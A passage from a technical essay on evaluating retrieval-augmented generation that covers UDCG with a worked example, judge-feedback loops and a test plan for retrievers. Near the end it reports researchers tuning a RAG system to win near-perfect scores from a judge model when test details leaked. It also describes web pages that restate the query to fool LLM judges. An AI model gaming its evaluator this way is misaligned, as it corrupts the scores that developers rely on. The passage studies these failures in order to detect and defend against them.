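Some of eRAG's lead may also come from questions that T5 can answer from memory. On those questions, every passage gets a high label and the final answer is correct, which raises the correlation however good or bad the retriever is. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that several retrieval metrics correlated strongly with people's ratings of the answers, sometimes more strongly than with whether the retriever had found the right text. The paper says it is implausible that retrieval quality alone explains these correlations.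 There too, easy questions may raise both the metrics and the ratings.

### A worked example of UDCG

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* proposes a score that also subtracts points for distracting passages. It is called Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG). Each passage $p$ first gets a utility for the question $q$:

$$u(q,p)=R(q,p)\,\big(1-p^{\mathrm{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)\big)$$

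$R$ is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The term in brackets is the probability of not abstaining, as in the distracting effect. For a list of $k$ passages,

$$\mathrm{UDCG}=\sigma\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i^{+}+\frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i^{-}\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $u_i^{+}$ is the utility of passage $i$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $u_i^{-}$ is the utility if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The weight $\gamma$ is 1/3, so a distracting passage takes away a third of what an equally strong relevant one adds.

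Here are some invented probabilities for the question of who pays for the trip to the next port:

| Passage | Contains the answer | Probability of abstaining | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Yes | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ticket contract | Yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Port agents | No | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| Packing list | No | 0.95 | −0.05 |

One retriever returns the first three passages. The positive utilities add up to 1.3, and dividing by three gives 0.433. The port-agents passage adds −0.7/9, or −0.078. The total is 0.356, and applying $\sigma$ gives a UDCG of 0.588. A second retriever returns the packing list in third place instead of the port-agents passage. Its total is 0.428 and its UDCG is 0.605. The two lists have the same NDCG, since both have relevant passages in the first two places, but the second is less likely to mislead the model.

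The scores look close partly because $\sigma$ compresses them. With $\gamma=1/3$, the total must lie between −1/3 and 1, so UDCG falls between 0.42 and 0.73. The order of the passages doesn't affect the score. A version with a separate weight for each position did about equally well, which fits Cuconasu and colleagues' finding that position matters little with ordinary search results.

To test UDCG, *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation* made ten lists of five passages for each question and compared each metric's ranking of the lists with the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation, averaged over six reading models and five datasets, was 0.64 for UDCG, 0.58 for counting relevant passages, 0.54 for NDCG and 0.18 for eRAG.

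The setup helps to explain why eRAG did so much worse than in Salemi and Zamani's experiment. An answer counted as correct only if the list had at least one relevant passage, and half of the lists had none. Any metric based on the same relevance labels can be used to identify the lists that must fail, but eRAG doesn't use those labels. The setup also compared lists for the same question, so eRAG couldn't benefit from differences in difficulty between questions. Requiring a relevant passage suits a service that mustn't answer without evidence, but it is less suitable for one that accepts any correct answer.

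Penalizing distracting passages seems useful. When Llama-3.1-8B read the top five passages by utility instead of the top five by relevance, its correct answers rose only from 73.5% to 75.1%, but its wrong answers fell from 10.6% to 4.9%. But UDCG needs the reading model's probabilities and a relevance label for every passage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied most of the labels in these experiments. If the same model labels both the training data and the test passages, UDCG is also circular.

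Scores based on evidence don't always predict answer quality. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports that retrieval scores based on nuggets (the separate facts that a good answer should include) reliably predict the quality of RAG output, though the link is weaker for complex systems, such as those that search repeatedly. But Ghosh and colleagues found that scores based on GPT-4.1's grades for how well passages support an answer didn't reliably predict answer quality on new topics. Before relying on a retrieval score, developers should check that it predicts answer quality in their own system.

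### Training repeatedly towards one judge

Training on a judge's labels usually helps at first, because most of the labels are right. The risk grows when a developer repeats the cycle, using each new retriever to find the candidates that the same judge labels next.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts irrelevant passages if they begin by repeating the query. In the first round, 5% of the irrelevant candidates begin this way, so the judge accepts 5% of them. The retriever learns to rank such passages higher, and in the next round they make up 20% of the irrelevant candidates. The judge now accepts 20%, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Its scores for the retriever keep rising, so evaluators can't detect the growing error from those scores alone.

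Clarke and Dietz expect something like this to happen across the field. They predict that today's strong correlation between human and automatic rankings will weaken as developers build model judges into their systems. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

In an extreme case, reported in *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a RAG system called CRUCIBLE to write its answers for a judge model. It achieved near-perfect scores when parts of the test, such as the prompt or the list of required nuggets, had leaked or were predictable. They recommend keeping tests blind and using several different evaluation methods. Hiding the prompt isn't enough, since the team behind uwc1 reached fifth place with a prompt that wasn't UMBRELA's.

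People who write web pages can also tailor them to the judge, using tricks such as those that worked in studies by Alaofi and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues. If a page opens by restating the query, the judge could label it as useful, the retriever could learn to favour pages like it, and the reading model could base its answer on it. If the retriever becomes popular, more people will have a reason to write this way.

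A developer can test for this by adding a restated query to the start of a few hundred irrelevant passages and measuring how far they rise in the results. Repeating the test after each round of training shows whether the retriever is becoming easier to manipulate. If it is, the altered passages make good hard negatives.

### Whether people can check the evidence

Even if answers improve, people may find them harder to verify. In a system that cites its sources, a user should be able to open a cited passage and find the statement that supports the answer. Training on model feedback does not specifically reward a retriever for supplying such passages.

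Attention can favour passages that don't state the answer, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment. A passage has no measured utility if it confirms something the model can already answer without it, although the user may not know the answer. Citing one of GainRAG's pseudo-passages would provide no evidence, because the reading model writes them from memory.

Passages that people label relevant may not contain checkable evidence either. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 examine such passages, and it found enough evidence for an answer in 63% of those from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 43% from TREC-COVID, and 19% from NFCorpus, a medical collection. Many of the rest were presumably on topic but didn't answer the question.

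Grades like these are a sensible first filter for citations. They predicted answer quality poorly, but they tended to pick out useful evidence, which is what a user checking a citation needs. The final check still has to involve people, because Ghosh and colleagues' two judge models gave conflicting results on whether the answers had improved.

### A test plan

A developer can compare the old and new retrievers with four tests. None of them should use the queries that supplied the training labels.

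1. **Collect new human labels.** Take about 300 queries from real users, combine the top five results from every retriever in the comparison, and shuffle them. People then grade each passage without knowing which retriever found it. With three retrievers and some overlap, this might come to 3,000 passages. At the nine cents per judgement that Zhang, Tang and colleagues assume for crowdsourced work, two grades for each passage would cost about $540. Specialist subjects need more expensive assessors. Existing labels can supplement these grades but, because of their gaps, shouldn't replace them.

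2. **Measure answers with an unseen reading model.** Use the target model and at least one model from another family that supplied no feedback. Report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, along with the accuracy without any passages. Small gains require many questions. If exactly one of the two retrievers leads to a correct answer on 20% of questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 4 points with 500 questions and 2 points with 2,000.

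3. **Use a different judge.** It should come from another model family and have a newly written prompt. Include a ranking made from the new human labels as a control, as Balog and colleagues did. If the judge scores the new retriever above this ranking, people should read the passages behind the difference before anyone believes the score. The judge that labelled the training data can score the results too, but only for comparison. A retriever that improves much more on the old judge's labels than on the new one's has probably learned the old judge's habits.

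4. **Have people check the citations.** Draw 200 answers from each system and hide which system wrote them. For each one, a reader tries to copy out the sentence in the cited passage that supports the answer. Record correctness and support separately. An answer can be right without support, or faithfully repeat a source that is wrong. It's also worth recording how long each check takes, because few users will search a long document for one sentence.

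The four tests may disagree. If only the judges' scores rise, the developer shouldn't switch to the new retriever. If the new retriever does worse on the old human labels but better on new ones, the old labels probably had gaps. If answers improve with the target model but not with the unseen one, the retriever may have learned something specific to that model, and the developer should test it again before changing models.

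If answers improve but fewer citations support them, the developer can try to restore that support while keeping the better answers. One option is to keep a passage as a positive training example only if a person, or a judge that people have checked, can find the supporting sentence in it. Another is to let the model read whatever helps it most, then run a second search for a source that states the answer and show that source to the user. The second search needs its own check, because it may find a page that repeats a wrong answer.
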